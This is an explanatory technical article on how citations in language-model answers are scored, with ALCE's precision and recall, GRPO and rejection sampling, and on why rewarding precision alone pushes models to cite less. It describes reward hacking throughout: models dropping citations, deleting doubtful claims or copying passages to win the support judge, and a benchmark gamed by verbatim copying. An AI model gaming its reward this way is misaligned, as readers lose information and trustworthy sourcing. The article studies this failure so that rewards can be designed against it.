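# Citation precision rewards and the incentive to cite nothing

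## How citations in generated answers are scored

An attributed answer is text from a language model in which statements are followed by citations to documents the reader can check. Search assistants such as Bing Chat and Perplexity made the format familiar. The system retrieves web pages related to the user's question, and the model writes a few sentences with numbered references. Language models produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and the references let a reader catch some of the false ones without doing the research from scratch.

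A generated answer can have any one of three faults without the others, so no single number grades it well, and researchers measure each fault separately. Its citations may point to real pages that are unrelated to the sentences they follow. Some of its sentences may have no citation. The answer may also leave out most of what the user wanted to know, even if every sentence has a sound citation.

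The first systems trained to cite sources learned from human judgments. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse the web and collect quoted passages as references. They scored its answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's GopherCite in a similar way to back its answers with verbatim quotes, and had raters mark whether each answer was plausible and whether the quote supported it.

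Human rating is expensive and hard for other groups to repeat, so Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, built ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation), a benchmark that uses software instead of human raters. Much of the later work on citations borrows its definitions. For example, *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to answers that cite multimodal documents.

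### The test for support

In ALCE, a system receives a question and a large collection of text split into 100-word passages. It retrieves some passages, writes an answer, and cites up to three passages for each sentence. Each sentence is scored as one statement, unless the answer is a list, in which case each item is scored as one statement. Gao and colleagues made no exception for sentences that need no source, such as "I'm happy to help", because they found that models rarely write them.

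The scores depend on judging whether a passage supports a sentence. ALCE treats this as a question of entailment, a standard task in language processing involving two texts, a premise and a hypothesis. The premise entails the hypothesis if someone relying only on the premise would conclude that the hypothesis is true. For example, "The bridge opened to trains in March 1889" entails "The bridge opened in the 1880s" but not "The bridge was the first in the city", even though the latter may well be true.

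A model called the support judge makes this decision. ALCE uses an 11-billion-parameter classifier from *TRUE* (2022), a survey and assessment of automatic methods for checking factual consistency. The classifier, fine-tuned on several entailment datasets, takes the cited passage as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis, and outputs 1 or 0. Other systems prompt a general language model to do the same job. Either way, the judgement concerns only the relation between the two texts, so a sentence that faithfully repeats a mistake in its source still passes.

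### What ALCE measures

**Citation recall** is the share of an answer's sentences that their citations fully support. For each sentence, ALCE joins all the cited passages into one text and runs the entailment test on it. The sentence scores 1 if it has at least one citation and the joined text entails it, and 0 otherwise. An uncited sentence and a wrongly cited one both score 0, so recall alone doesn't show which fault an answer has. *Ground Every Sentence* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the share of sentences with an attribution as a separate figure.

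**Citation precision** is the share of the citations given that help to support their sentence. The definition here is less obvious, because a sentence can rest on several passages together. Write φ(premise, hypothesis) for the judge's output, *s* for the sentence, *C* for the set of passages it cites and *c* for one of them. Gao and colleagues call *c* irrelevant if two conditions both hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0: the passage does not support the sentence alone;
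- φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1: the other passages support the sentence without it.

A citation scores 1 if it is not irrelevant and its sentence has a recall of 1. The answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

**Answer coverage** is the share of a question's required facts that the answer contains. Gao and colleagues classify it as "correctness". It doesn't use the citations, but it needs a list of required facts that exists before the model answers. ALCE takes its lists from three older question sets, with about a thousand questions from each.

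*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) contains ambiguous factual questions, such as who ruled France in 1830, when the country had two rulers. Each question has two to six short answers that a complete reply must contain. *QAMPARI* (2022) contains questions whose answer is a list, such as the films Gong Li has acted in. Each list has at least five correct items, and the average is thirteen. ELI5 takes its how, why and what questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where users reply in paragraphs.

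The lists differ in quality. For ASQA, ALCE checks whether the text contains each short answer or a known alias of it. For QAMPARI, it matches the items but gives full marks for five or more correct ones, so a model that stops at five out of thirteen loses nothing. Gao and colleagues justify this by saying that users often want only a few examples. ELI5 has no short answers, so they had a language model extract three claims from the human reply to each question, and the support judge checks whether the generated answer entails each claim. They inspected 120 of these claims by hand and found 112 relevant and faithful to the reply. Three claims are still a thin summary of a long explanation, and Gao and colleagues concede that the claims may miss other good answers to an open question.

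### One answer scored by hand

Suppose a model is given an invented question in the style of ASQA, "When did the Ferrin Bridge open?" The list of required facts has five dates: 1889 for trains, 1931 for cars, 1974 for the reopening after a flood, 1998 for cyclists and 2016 for trams. This list is longer than usual, since ASQA questions have 3.4 short answers on average, according to *Answering Ambiguous Questions with a Database of Questions, Answers, and Revisions* (2023). The model retrieves five passages, A to E, and writes four sentences.

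| Sentence | Passages cited | Sentence supported? | Score of each citation | Required fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Ferrin Bridge opened to trains in 1889. | A | 1 | A: 1 | 1889 |
| Cars followed in 1931, after the city had bought the bridge from the railway. | B, C | 1 | B: 1, C: 0 | 1931 |
| A flood closed it in 1972, and it reopened in 1974. | none | 0 | nothing to score | 1974 |
| It is 412 metres long and stands on nine piers. | D, E | 1 | D: 1, E: 1 | none |

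Passage A states the first sentence. Passage B fully describes the purchase and the cars, while passage C describes the paint on the ironwork. C alone doesn't support the second sentence, and B supports it without C, so C meets both conditions and scores 0. The third sentence is correct but uncited, so it fails on recall. It doesn't affect precision because it adds no citation to the count.

The fourth sentence shows why the definition has two conditions. Passage D gives only the length and passage E gives only the number of piers, so neither supports the sentence alone. But removing either one leaves the sentence unsupported, so both citations score 1.

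| Measure | Divides by | This answer |
|---|---|---|
| Citation precision | citations given | 4 of 5 = 0.80 |
| Citation recall | sentences written | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| Answer coverage | facts required | 3 of 5 = 0.60 |

The middle column matters most for training because the model's output sets two of the divisors. The number of citations is the divisor of precision, and the number of sentences is the divisor of recall. The model can't change the list of required facts, which is used for coverage. The sentence about length and piers raises recall a little but doesn't change coverage, because nobody asked about the piers. The missing dates for cyclists and trams lower coverage but don't affect the other two scores.

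### How far to trust the scores

Small changes in the rule for precision can move the score a lot. Suppose passage C had also told the full story of 1931. ALCE would count the citation to C, even though B already covers everything, because C supports the sentence alone, and precision would rise to 5 of 5. Gao and colleagues intended this because writers often cite a second source for credibility, and a reader of medical advice may be glad of one. *Think&Cite* (Li and Ng, 2024) uses a stricter rule, under which a citation counts only if the sentence loses its support without it. Neither B nor C would then count, since either could be removed and the other would still support the sentence, and the same answer would drop to 3 of 5.

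Precision also depends on recall. Suppose the fourth sentence had also said that the piers are granite, which no passage mentions. The sentence as a whole would then lack support, so D and E would both score 0, although each is as relevant as before, and precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.40.

If a sentence cites three passages, and the first partially supports it by confirming some of what the other two establish together, ALCE marks the first as irrelevant, though a human reader probably wouldn't. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that no existing model could reliably detect partial support. They tried prompting ChatGPT to do it and got poor results. Their comparison with human annotators supports this. Agreement on recall was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while agreement on precision was only moderate (0.53). When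 ALCE flagged a citation as irrelevant, the annotators agreed about two times in three.

*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports scores for gpt-3.5-turbo under ALCE's rules and under a revised version of them. Recall hardly differs, at 23.7 and 26.1 per cent, but precision is 39.5 per cent under one set of rules and 72.3 per cent under the other. Precision figures from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same definition and the same judge.

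In practice, an answer can score well on citations and poorly on coverage, or the reverse. Gao and colleagues tried to cheat their own benchmark on ASQA by copying the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage and citing that passage. This answer scored 98.7 per cent on both citation recall and citation precision, because a passage entails its own sentences. Its coverage was 18.9 per cent, against 40.4 for the March 2023 version of ChatGPT answering normally. Copying the entire passage raised both citation scores to 99.4 and coverage to 35.1, and only the fluency score, which compares the text with human answers, revealed the copying.

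On ELI5, by contrast, ChatGPT covered more of the required claims when it answered from memory (18.6 per cent) than when it had five retrieved passages (12.0 per cent). But its answers from memory had lower citation recall. When the researchers attached the best-matching passage to each sentence afterwards, recall was 15.5 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the answers written from passages.

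Many papers combine the two citation scores into one, the **citation F1**, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) defines as their harmonic mean, or twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. For the bridge answer it is 0.77. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't make up for very low recall with perfect precision. But the F1 can stay almost the same when a moderate loss in one score is offset by a gain in the other. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) took answers by Llama-3.1-70B, removed the citations, and had a smaller, specially trained model add new ones. Recall fell from 61.4 to 54.8 per cent and precision rose from 58.1 to 65.9, but the F1 only went from 59.7 to 59.8. The F1 also doesn't measure coverage.

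### From score to training signal

A benchmark score turns into a training signal once somebody uses it to decide which answers a model should give more often. The simplest way is **rejection sampling**. The model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and the best one becomes a training example: the model then practises reproducing it, as it would with an answer from a human expert. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, train in this way with ALCE's own measures as the score. (The name is ambiguous. In the WebGPT work, rejection sampling means picking the best of several answers at the moment of use, with no training afterwards.)

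Gao and colleagues ran only the selection step, which takes little compute and previews what such training would encourage. They had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On ASQA, recall rose from 73.6 to 84.8 per cent and precision from 72.5 to 81.6, while coverage barely changed, from 40.4 to 40.2. On ELI5, recall rose from 51.1 to 69.3 and coverage fell from 12.0 to 11.4.

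Part of the gain was also an artefact of the judge, because picking the answer with the best score sometimes means picking one that the judge has overrated. On the sample of ASQA answers that people checked, recall rose by 8.6 points when scored with ALCE and by 4.6 points when scored by the annotators. On ELI5 the two gains were closer, at 10.2 and 8.9 points.

Reinforcement learning also uses the bad answers. The model samples an answer, a program computes its reward, and an update makes the words of that answer more likely if the reward was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. Another term usually penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point. The difficulty is that something has to estimate the expected reward. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), the older standard method, a second network called the critic learns to predict it, and the critic is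 typically as large as the model being trained.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the critic. DeepSeek introduced it for its DeepSeekMath model, and it remains in wide use; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) is a recent example. The model samples a group of answers to one question, and the group's own average serves as the expectation. Each sampled answer is a rollout. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that sets the direction and strength of the push:

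advantage = (reward of the rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the reward is citation precision, and the bridge answer, which scores 0.80, is one of four rollouts. The others score 1.00, 0.80 and 0.60. The mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.14, so the best rollout gets an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. The bridge answer is decent but average for its group, so its advantage is zero and the update neither encourages nor discourages it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that GRPO often runs with many more samples per question than older methods because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

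Because of the division by the standard deviation, a small difference in precision, if it is the only difference within the group, pushes the model as hard as the difference between total failure and total success. Rewards of 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 give the best rollout an advantage of 1.73, and so do rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. If all four rollouts score the same, the reward does not push the model in any direction.

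Only the differences between rewards in a group affect the advantages, so adding 0.3 to every reward changes nothing. Precision is undefined for an answer with no citations, because it would be zero divided by zero, so the designer of the reward has to choose a score for that case. Whether the model learns to write more answers without citations depends on how that score compares with the rewards for answers with citations in the same group.

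## Why precision alone rewards fewer citations

Designers have a good reason to include precision in a reward, because if the reward only measures whether the citations contain enough evidence, a model can satisfy it by citing every passage it retrieved. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains a search agent with GRPO, calls this "citation hacking" and includes a penalty for irrelevant citations in its reward. Rewarding precision also penalizes irrelevant citations. In *SelfCite* (2025), precision fell from 77.9 to 73.6 per cent under a rule that always selected the candidate answer citing the most text.

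A model can also raise its precision by removing its weaker citations, and precision keeps rising even after the model starts removing citations that would have helped the reader.

### When the reward is a fraction

Suppose an answer makes several claims and the model can attach one citation to each. Write p_i for the probability that the support judge accepts the citation on claim *i*. These probabilities differ because the retrieved passages settle some claims and only hint at others. If the model cites *k* of its claims, then

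expected precision = (sum of p_i over the cited claims) ÷ k

Expected precision is the average of p_i over the cited claims. An average can't exceed its largest member, so no choice of citations beats citing only the claim with the highest p_i. Adding a second citation lowers the expected score unless its p_i is equally high.

In this example, a model has five claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. It cites them in that order and can stop at any point. The last two columns of the table are for a different kind of reward, which adds up points for citations instead of taking a fraction.

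| Claims cited | Expected precision | Sum: +1 good, −1 bad | Sum: +1 good, −2 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.925 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 2.30 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 2.50 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 2.30 | 0.95 |

A model that cites all five claims gives the reader 3.65 good citations on average and scores 0.73. If it cites only the first, it gives the reader 0.95 good citations and scores 0.95.

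A larger penalty for bad citations makes this worse if the reward is still divided by the number of citations. In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Goyal trained Llama 3.1 8B to list real medical papers from memory. The reward adds 1 for each real reference and subtracts 2 for each fabricated one, then divides the total by the number of references. For the five claims, that formula gives 0.19 for citing them all and 0.85 for citing only the first, so the gap grows from 0.22 to 0.66. Goyal also deducts up to 0.1 for sentences without a citation, which is too little to close the gap.

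All this assumes the model can identify its surest claim. If it can't, and cites one claim at random, its expected precision is 0.73, the same as for citing all five, so it has no incentive to cite less, at least when training optimizes average reward.

Rejection sampling is different because it keeps only the best of several answers, so a lucky answer can be selected. If the judge's verdicts are independent, a model that cites one random claim gets a perfect score in 73 per cent of its answers, while a model that cites all five gets one in only 16 per cent (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4). The answers with fewer citations will tend to be selected, and training will then reinforce them, even though the model cannot identify which claims are safe to cite.

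### When the reward is a sum

Now let the reward add *a* for each good citation and take off *b* for each bad one. Citing claim *i* changes the expected reward by

a·p_i − b·(1 − p_i)

which is positive only when p_i is greater than b/(a + b). The model can judge each citation separately, because adding a doubtful one no longer dilutes the credit for the others. With a = b = 1 the threshold is one half, so the best policy cites four claims and leaves out the one at 0.4. If a bad citation costs twice as much as a good one earns, the threshold is two thirds and the best policy cites three.

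Researchers have trained models with rewards like this. Huang and colleagues add 0.2 for each relevant citation and subtract 0.2 for each irrelevant one. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026), on English and Hindi chat models, uses weights of +5 and −5. Under the citation terms alone, adding a citation raises the expected reward when its probability of being relevant is above one half, though both rewards have other terms that can shift this threshold.

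If *b* is zero, the threshold is also zero, so every citation is worth trying. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*. Their reward gives 0.5 for a statement that contains a required answer, adds 0.5 if its citation is correct and subtracts 0.5 if it isn't. Qwen3-8B answered 52.5 per cent of the QAMPARI questions after training with the deduction, and nearly all of them after training without it. The retrieved documents were sufficient for only 29.5 per cent of the questions.

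A sum discourages citing less than a fraction does, and the designer can tune it, but it still doesn't account for what the reader needs. The claim at 0.4 may be the one the question was about, and a sum with equal weights discourages citing it. The same sum gives nearly a full point for each obvious statement the model can cite safely, which encourages padding.

### What the model does with a doubtful claim

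Suppose the doubtful claim is that the Ferrin Bridge closed after a flood in 1972 and reopened in 1974. The model can keep the claim but drop its citation, delete the claim, or reword it to match a retrieved passage so closely that the judge will almost certainly accept it.

If the model drops the citation, the reader still learns about 1974 but has to find a source to check it. The claims that lose their citations this way are the ones the passages support least, so they tend to need checking most. A careful reader will notice the missing citation, but a hurried one may trust the sentence because those around it have citations.

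Deleting the sentence gets exactly the same precision as dropping its citation. For the reader it is much worse, because nothing in the answer shows that anything is missing. Someone who asks when the bridge opened and gets 1889, with a sound reference, has no reason to suspect a flood. (Adding citation recall to the reward penalises the uncited sentence but not the deleted one.)

Rewriting a claim to match its source more closely raises p_i. If the model can bring all five claims to 0.99 by copying, it scores 0.99 however many of them it cites, so it no longer gains by citing less. But the answer becomes less useful to the reader, because a passage rarely addresses the user's question directly, and near-quotations can't compare two sources or put a technical point in plain words. Close rewriting also tends to narrow the claim. "Cars followed in 1931, after the city had bought the bridge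 from the railway" might become "The bridge opened to cars in 1931", which is safer but leaves out the reason. Huang and colleagues noticed that their models' answers became more extractive with training.

Precision gives equal scores to an answer that keeps an uncited claim and one that deletes it, so which one a model learns to produce depends on the other terms in the reward and on the model's existing behavior.

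### How GRPO finds the sparse policy

A policy can be optimal without training finding it. GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model samples, so if the model never writes a sparsely cited answer, training can't reinforce one, however well it would score.

In the earlier group of four rollouts, which scored 1.00, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60, the first might cite one claim while the others cite five. The first has an advantage of +1.41, so the update makes all of its tokens more likely, including the full stops that come where the other rollouts have a citation. On the next question, the model is slightly more likely to leave citations out.

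How often this happens depends on how common sparse answers are at the start. If the model writes one with probability *s*, a group of *G* rollouts contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − s)^G. Goyal used groups of four, and Sim and colleagues used groups of eight. If *s* is 1 per cent, about 4 per cent of groups of four and 8 per cent of groups of eight contain a sparse answer. Over a thousand questions, that is plenty to learn from. If *s* is 0.01 per cent, a thousand groups of four would probably contain none.

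The model can go from five citations to one gradually. In the table, expected precision rises each time the model drops its weakest citation, from 0.730 to 0.813, then to 0.883 and so on. Ordinary answers vary by a citation or two, so training can easily reach the first step and then the next. The score set for an uncited answer determines whether dropping the last citation also raises the reward.

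Once the model cites only its surest claim, the reward gives it no incentive to cite more. Each rollout passes with probability 0.95, so if the verdicts are independent, all four pass in 81 per cent of groups. Those groups provide no training signal because their scores are identical. In the other 19 per cent, at least one rollout fails, and GRPO pushes the model away from it, toward a safer claim or a closer paraphrase. A rollout that tries a second citation can at best tie with a perfect score, and it scores lower whenever the second citation fails.

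*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) describes a related collapse in models trained to reason briefly. This collapse also comes from groups with equal rewards, and the paper links it to length penalties, which often lead to a sudden drop in output length and accuracy. The paper studies problem solving, so it shows that rewarding short outputs can lead to collapse, but not that rewarding citation precision does.

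A model that rarely answers can learn to answer more often if the reward gives it points for doing so. In the experiments by Sim and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered between 1 and 4 per cent of questions before training and all of them afterwards. Their reward gave points for correct statements, so the rare rollouts that contained one scored higher than the others in their groups. Precision, by contrast, gives no points for an additional good citation.

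### What slows it down

The prompt has the most direct effect. If it includes an instruction to cite a source after every sentence, with examples, answers with few citations will be rare in the first groups. The format can also restrict how many citations the model can give. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO to find the paper that a passage cites, and rewards it only for picking the right one. The model has to select exactly one paper, so it can't improve its score by citing less.

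The starting model also affects how often answers with few citations appear. Huang and colleagues found that the original Llama 2 7B cited a source for very few of its sentences even after seeing examples, and its citation recall on ASQA was 14 per cent. They trained it to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers, which raised recall to 75 per cent, before applying their rewards. Under a reward for precision alone, the original model would have produced answers with few citations in almost every group, while the model that had imitated ChatGPT would have produced far fewer of them.

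Another brake is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Training then maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, where β is a number the designer chooses. If a model writes only two kinds of answer, sparse and full, the best achievable policy follows a simple formula:

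odds of a sparse answer after training = odds before training × e^(reward gap ÷ β)

An answer that cites only one of the five claims earns 0.22 more reward than one that cites all five. Suppose the starting model writes such a sparse answer once in a hundred times. The best policy then writes one 8 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, 71 per cent of the time with β at 0.04, and almost always with β at 0.01. If the starting model writes a sparse answer only once in ten thousand times, a β of 0.04 keeps the rate at about 2 per cent.

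GRPO weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward by dividing the differences between rewards in a group by their standard deviation. Rewards between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles every difference. But when all the rewards in a group are equal, the KL penalty still pulls the model back toward its original citation behavior.

In Goyal's run, the model could have raised its average reward immediately by citing nothing, but training did not find that policy. The reward there checks only whether a cited paper exists, not whether it supports the claim, but it creates a similar incentive to cite less. Before training, the model fabricated 85.5 per cent of its references and its average reward was −1.56, while an answer with no references scored −1. At the best checkpoint, the average had only reached −1.31, and the number of references per answer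 had risen slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7. The most likely explanation is that a model that usually lists seven references will rarely produce an answer with none, and each group contained only four answers.

Goyal also looked at the few answers with a positive reward. Before training, these answers had 2.5 references on average, compared with 7.2 for all answers, which Goyal calls an exploit. After training they had 7.5, and Goyal concludes that the model was earning its reward honestly. The comparison includes only three answers out of 160 before training and four afterwards.

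Short lists are also more likely to earn a positive reward by chance, but under GRPO this advantage is roughly cancelled by their higher chance of being entirely fabricated. If each reference is real with an independent probability of 14.5 per cent, a list of two is entirely real 2.1 per cent of the time, while a list of seven has the five real references it needs for a positive reward about 0.1 per cent of the time. The list of two is entirely fabricated 73 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for the list of seven. The stable reference count is better evidence that the model didn't learn to cite less. The share of groups with four equal scores also fell from 10 to 2 per cent during training, so the rewards were still providing a training signal.

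### The nearest training runs

No published training run appears to have used citation precision as its only reward. The incentive to cite less has been derived in theory, but nobody has shown how a model behaves after long training under it. A few experiments used similar enough setups to be informative.

In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) trained one model on citation rewards alone. The main term was an F1 score that compared the cited sections of law with a fixed list of the correct ones. On questions like those in training, this score rose from 0.43 to 0.67, while answer coverage fell slightly, from 0.556 to 0.548. When the researchers added a reward for answer quality, coverage rose to between 0.67 and 0.72, depending on the reward, and the citation score was slightly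 higher, at 0.70 to 0.72. On a harder set of tax rulings, the model trained on citations alone cited worse than before training. Because leaving out a section on the fixed list lowers the F1 score, this is a weak test of the incentive to cite less.

In one rejection-sampling run, Huang and colleagues removed the reward for correct content but kept the rewards for citation recall and precision. On QAMPARI, where the answers are lists, coverage fell from 17.5 to 12.6 per cent. On ASQA and ELI5 it fell by less than one point, and the answers became slightly longer.

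Sim and colleagues report something closer to the predicted behaviour in models that had already learned from GPT-4's answers before the reward was applied. On ASQA, Qwen3-8B still answered about two thirds of the questions, but its score for correct content fell from 63.9 to 52.4 while its citation F1 rose from 80.7 to 89.3. They suggest that the strict reward may have taught the model to return "only one or two confident answers" when the documents contained more. They also blame exact string matching, which marks a correct answer as wrong over small differences in wording. On QAMPARI, both scores fell in all four models they tested, so caution alone can't explain the results.

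*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) provides the nearest measured case outside citations. It reports that a model rewarded only for the accuracy of its claims learned to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Yet in the paper's comparison of rewards, training on the accuracy term alone raised accuracy from 45.0 to 69.7 per cent and the number of supported claims per answer from 23.5 to 30.0. This is perhaps because the term divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one, so an answer with a single claim earns at most 0.5.

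Adding the extra one to the divisor changes the expected scores for the five citations to 0.48 for citing one claim, 0.66 for three and 0.61 for all five. The best policy then cites three claims instead of one, and an answer with no citations scores zero.

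## What an answer without citations scores

For an answer with no citations, precision is zero divided by zero, so a scoring program needs a rule for this case. It can give full marks because the answer contains no bad citations, zero because it contains no good ones, or a fixed negative score to discourage leaving out citations. It can also exclude the answer from the average.

This choice can reverse a benchmark ranking. Suppose system A cites sources in half of its answers, with a precision of 0.90 in those, and system B cites sources in every answer, with a precision of 0.80. A scores 0.95 if uncited answers get full marks, 0.90 if the program leaves them out, and 0.45 if they get zero. B scores 0.80 in all three cases.

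In training, the score for an uncited answer works like a confidence threshold. If a model's surest claim has probability p of passing, citing only that claim earns p on average, so the model should cite it only when p is higher than the score for citing nothing. If that score is 1, the model should never cite. If it is 0.5, the model should cite only when the claim is more likely than not to pass, and if it is 0, any guess is worth making. Precision can't be negative, so a score below 0 leads to the same best policy as a score of 0.

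### The floor inside a GRPO group

A negative floor also adds very little pressure to cite under GRPO. For example, a group of four rollouts might have one with no citations and three with precisions of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.60.

| Score for the uncited rollout | Its advantage | Advantage at 0.80 | Advantage at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 0 | −1.68 | +0.76 | +0.15 |
| −1 | −1.72 | +0.66 | +0.40 |
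| left out of the group | none | +0.71 | −1.41 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to −1 only moves the uncited rollout's advantage from −1.68 to −1.72. In a group of four, a single bad rollout's advantage can't fall below −1.73, however low its reward, because its low score also raises the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The lower floor has a larger effect on the cited rollouts. The gap in advantage between the answers scoring 0.80 and 0.60 shrinks from 0.61 to 0.26, and the weaker one gets a larger positive advantage. A very low floor therefore teaches the model to cite something, but teaches it less about citing well in any group that includes an uncited answer.

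The effect of excluding an uncited rollout depends on the training method. Under GRPO, it is much like giving the rollout the average reward. In rejection sampling, a rollout without a score can't be selected, so excluding it has the same effect as giving it the lowest score.

### What scoring programs do

The score for an uncited answer is often visible only in the code. Citekit is a toolkit for systems that cite sources, and the evaluator that SHEN1017 uploaded to Hugging Face follows ALCE closely. It loads the same TRUE classifier, checks at most three citations per sentence and applies the same two conditions for an irrelevant citation. Its main scoring function gives uncited and empty answers zero for both recall and precision. A second function gets the same result by adding 0.00000001 to both divisors. A third skips empty answers, so a model could raise its average there by returning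 nothing for its hardest questions, which would lose it points under the main function.

By default, the main function reads only the first three sentences of an answer, so an answer whose first citation comes in the fourth scores as if it had none. The function also leaves citations to nonexistent passages out of the divisor when it computes precision. If an answer has one good citation and another sentence cites passage 9 when the model received only five passages, its precision is 1.0. The second function counts the invented citation and gives 0.5.

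A benchmark can also leave out uncited answers without an explicit rule. If it divides the number of supporting citations in all the answers by the total number of citations, an answer with no citations adds nothing to either count. TREC, the evaluation conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports both this pooled score and the average of the scores for each question. For one system entered in 2025, 1,034 of 1,256 citations supported their sentences, a pooled score of 0.823, while the average across questions was 0.843. The average is higher because answers with fewer citations tended to have a slightly larger share of supporting ones.

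*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores citations by both a share and a count. Its 100 tasks call for long reports based on web research. A judge model extracts each statement with the web address it cites, merges pairs that repeat one fact from one page, and checks the remaining pairs against the pages. Citation accuracy is the share of pairs that pass, and effective citations are the average number that pass per task. A report with no web addresses produces no pairs, so its accuracy is undefined, but its task still counts as zero in the average for effective citations. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) also uses both scores.

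Counting effective citations also makes sparse citing visible. GPT-4.1 with web search looks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research on accuracy alone, at 87.8 per cent to 81.4 per cent, but it had only 4.4 effective citations per task, compared with 111 for Gemini.

The benchmark's quality score, by contrast, comes from a judge model that compares a report with a reference report. Du and colleagues first remove the citation formatting, because long or complicated citation styles can distort the judge's scores. This makes sense for measuring the quality of the writing, but a report with no citations then loses nothing on quality, so training on that score alone would give a model no incentive to keep its citations.

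*AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) includes ScholarQA-CS2, a long-form question set with 100 test questions in computer science. A language model judges the answers against rubrics. A rubric can score an answer's content whether or not it cites anything, so how many points an answer loses by citing nothing depends on how much of the grade is for citations.

### Asking for more than one citation

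A floor applies only to answers with no citations. A designer who wants more citations can set a minimum number and give every answer below it the floor score. A gentler version divides the number of good citations by the number given or by the minimum, whichever is larger. The table shows the expected scores for the five claims used earlier, whose citations pass with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

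| Citations given | Floor of 0 | Floor of −1 below three citations | Divide by at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.950 | −1 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.925 | −1 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |
| 4 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

Both versions move the best policy from one citation to three, and neither gives the model a reason to exceed that minimum. Training reaches three more easily under the gentler rule, because each of the first three citations raises the score. Under the strict rule, a model that usually gives one citation gains nothing by adding a second, and a group in which every rollout falls short of three provides no training signal.

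Adding a constant to the divisor, as Chen and colleagues do, has a similar effect if the constant is large enough. The tiny constant in Citekit's code only gives the undefined case a value. For these claims, the constant would have to exceed 4.1 for the fifth citation to raise the score.

No single minimum suits every question. If a question has one short answer, a minimum of three citations rewards the model for adding two obvious, cited statements that nobody asked for, or for attaching its one good source to three sentences. Merging repeated facts, as in DeepResearch Bench, would prevent the model from reusing one source this way. Adding obvious statements is harder to prevent because the extra citations do support their sentences.

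### A training run with a negative floor

Goyal used a floor of −1 when training Llama 3.1 8B to cite medical papers from memory. The work is a Stanford course project from 2026, a student report with a single random seed, so it shows what happened in one case and can't settle how floors work in general. Goyal's hypothesis was that a language model remembers many real references, but that ordinary training on predicting the next word gives it no incentive to produce them. In full, the reward for an answer with N references is

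R = (valid − 2 × invalid) ÷ N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

and R = −1 when N = 0.

A reference counts as valid if it exists, whether or not it supports the claim. A program looks it up in CrossRef and OpenAlex, two indexes of scholarly publications, and accepts it if the title, authors and year match closely enough. In a test on 47 references that Goyal already knew to be real or fake, the program accepted no fake ones and rejected about 8 per cent of the real ones.

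Goyal trained the model on 1,479 questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, sampling four answers to each. The score stopped improving after 750 questions, so Goyal went back to that checkpoint and continued with a constant learning rate to see whether the shrinking learning rate had caused the plateau. The last column of the table, calculated from Goyal's figures, shows how much more an answer with no references would have scored than the average answer.

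| Checkpoint | Mean reward | Fabricated references | References per answer | Lead of an uncited answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.564 | 85.5% | 7.24 | 0.56 |
| 250 | −1.461 | 81.6% | 7.61 | 0.46 |
| 500 | −1.462 | 81.0% | 7.33 | 0.46 |
| 750 | −1.307 | 76.7% | 7.70 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | −1.356 | 79.2% | 7.64 | 0.36 |
| 1,000, constant rate | −1.326 | 77.8% | 7.64 | 0.33 |
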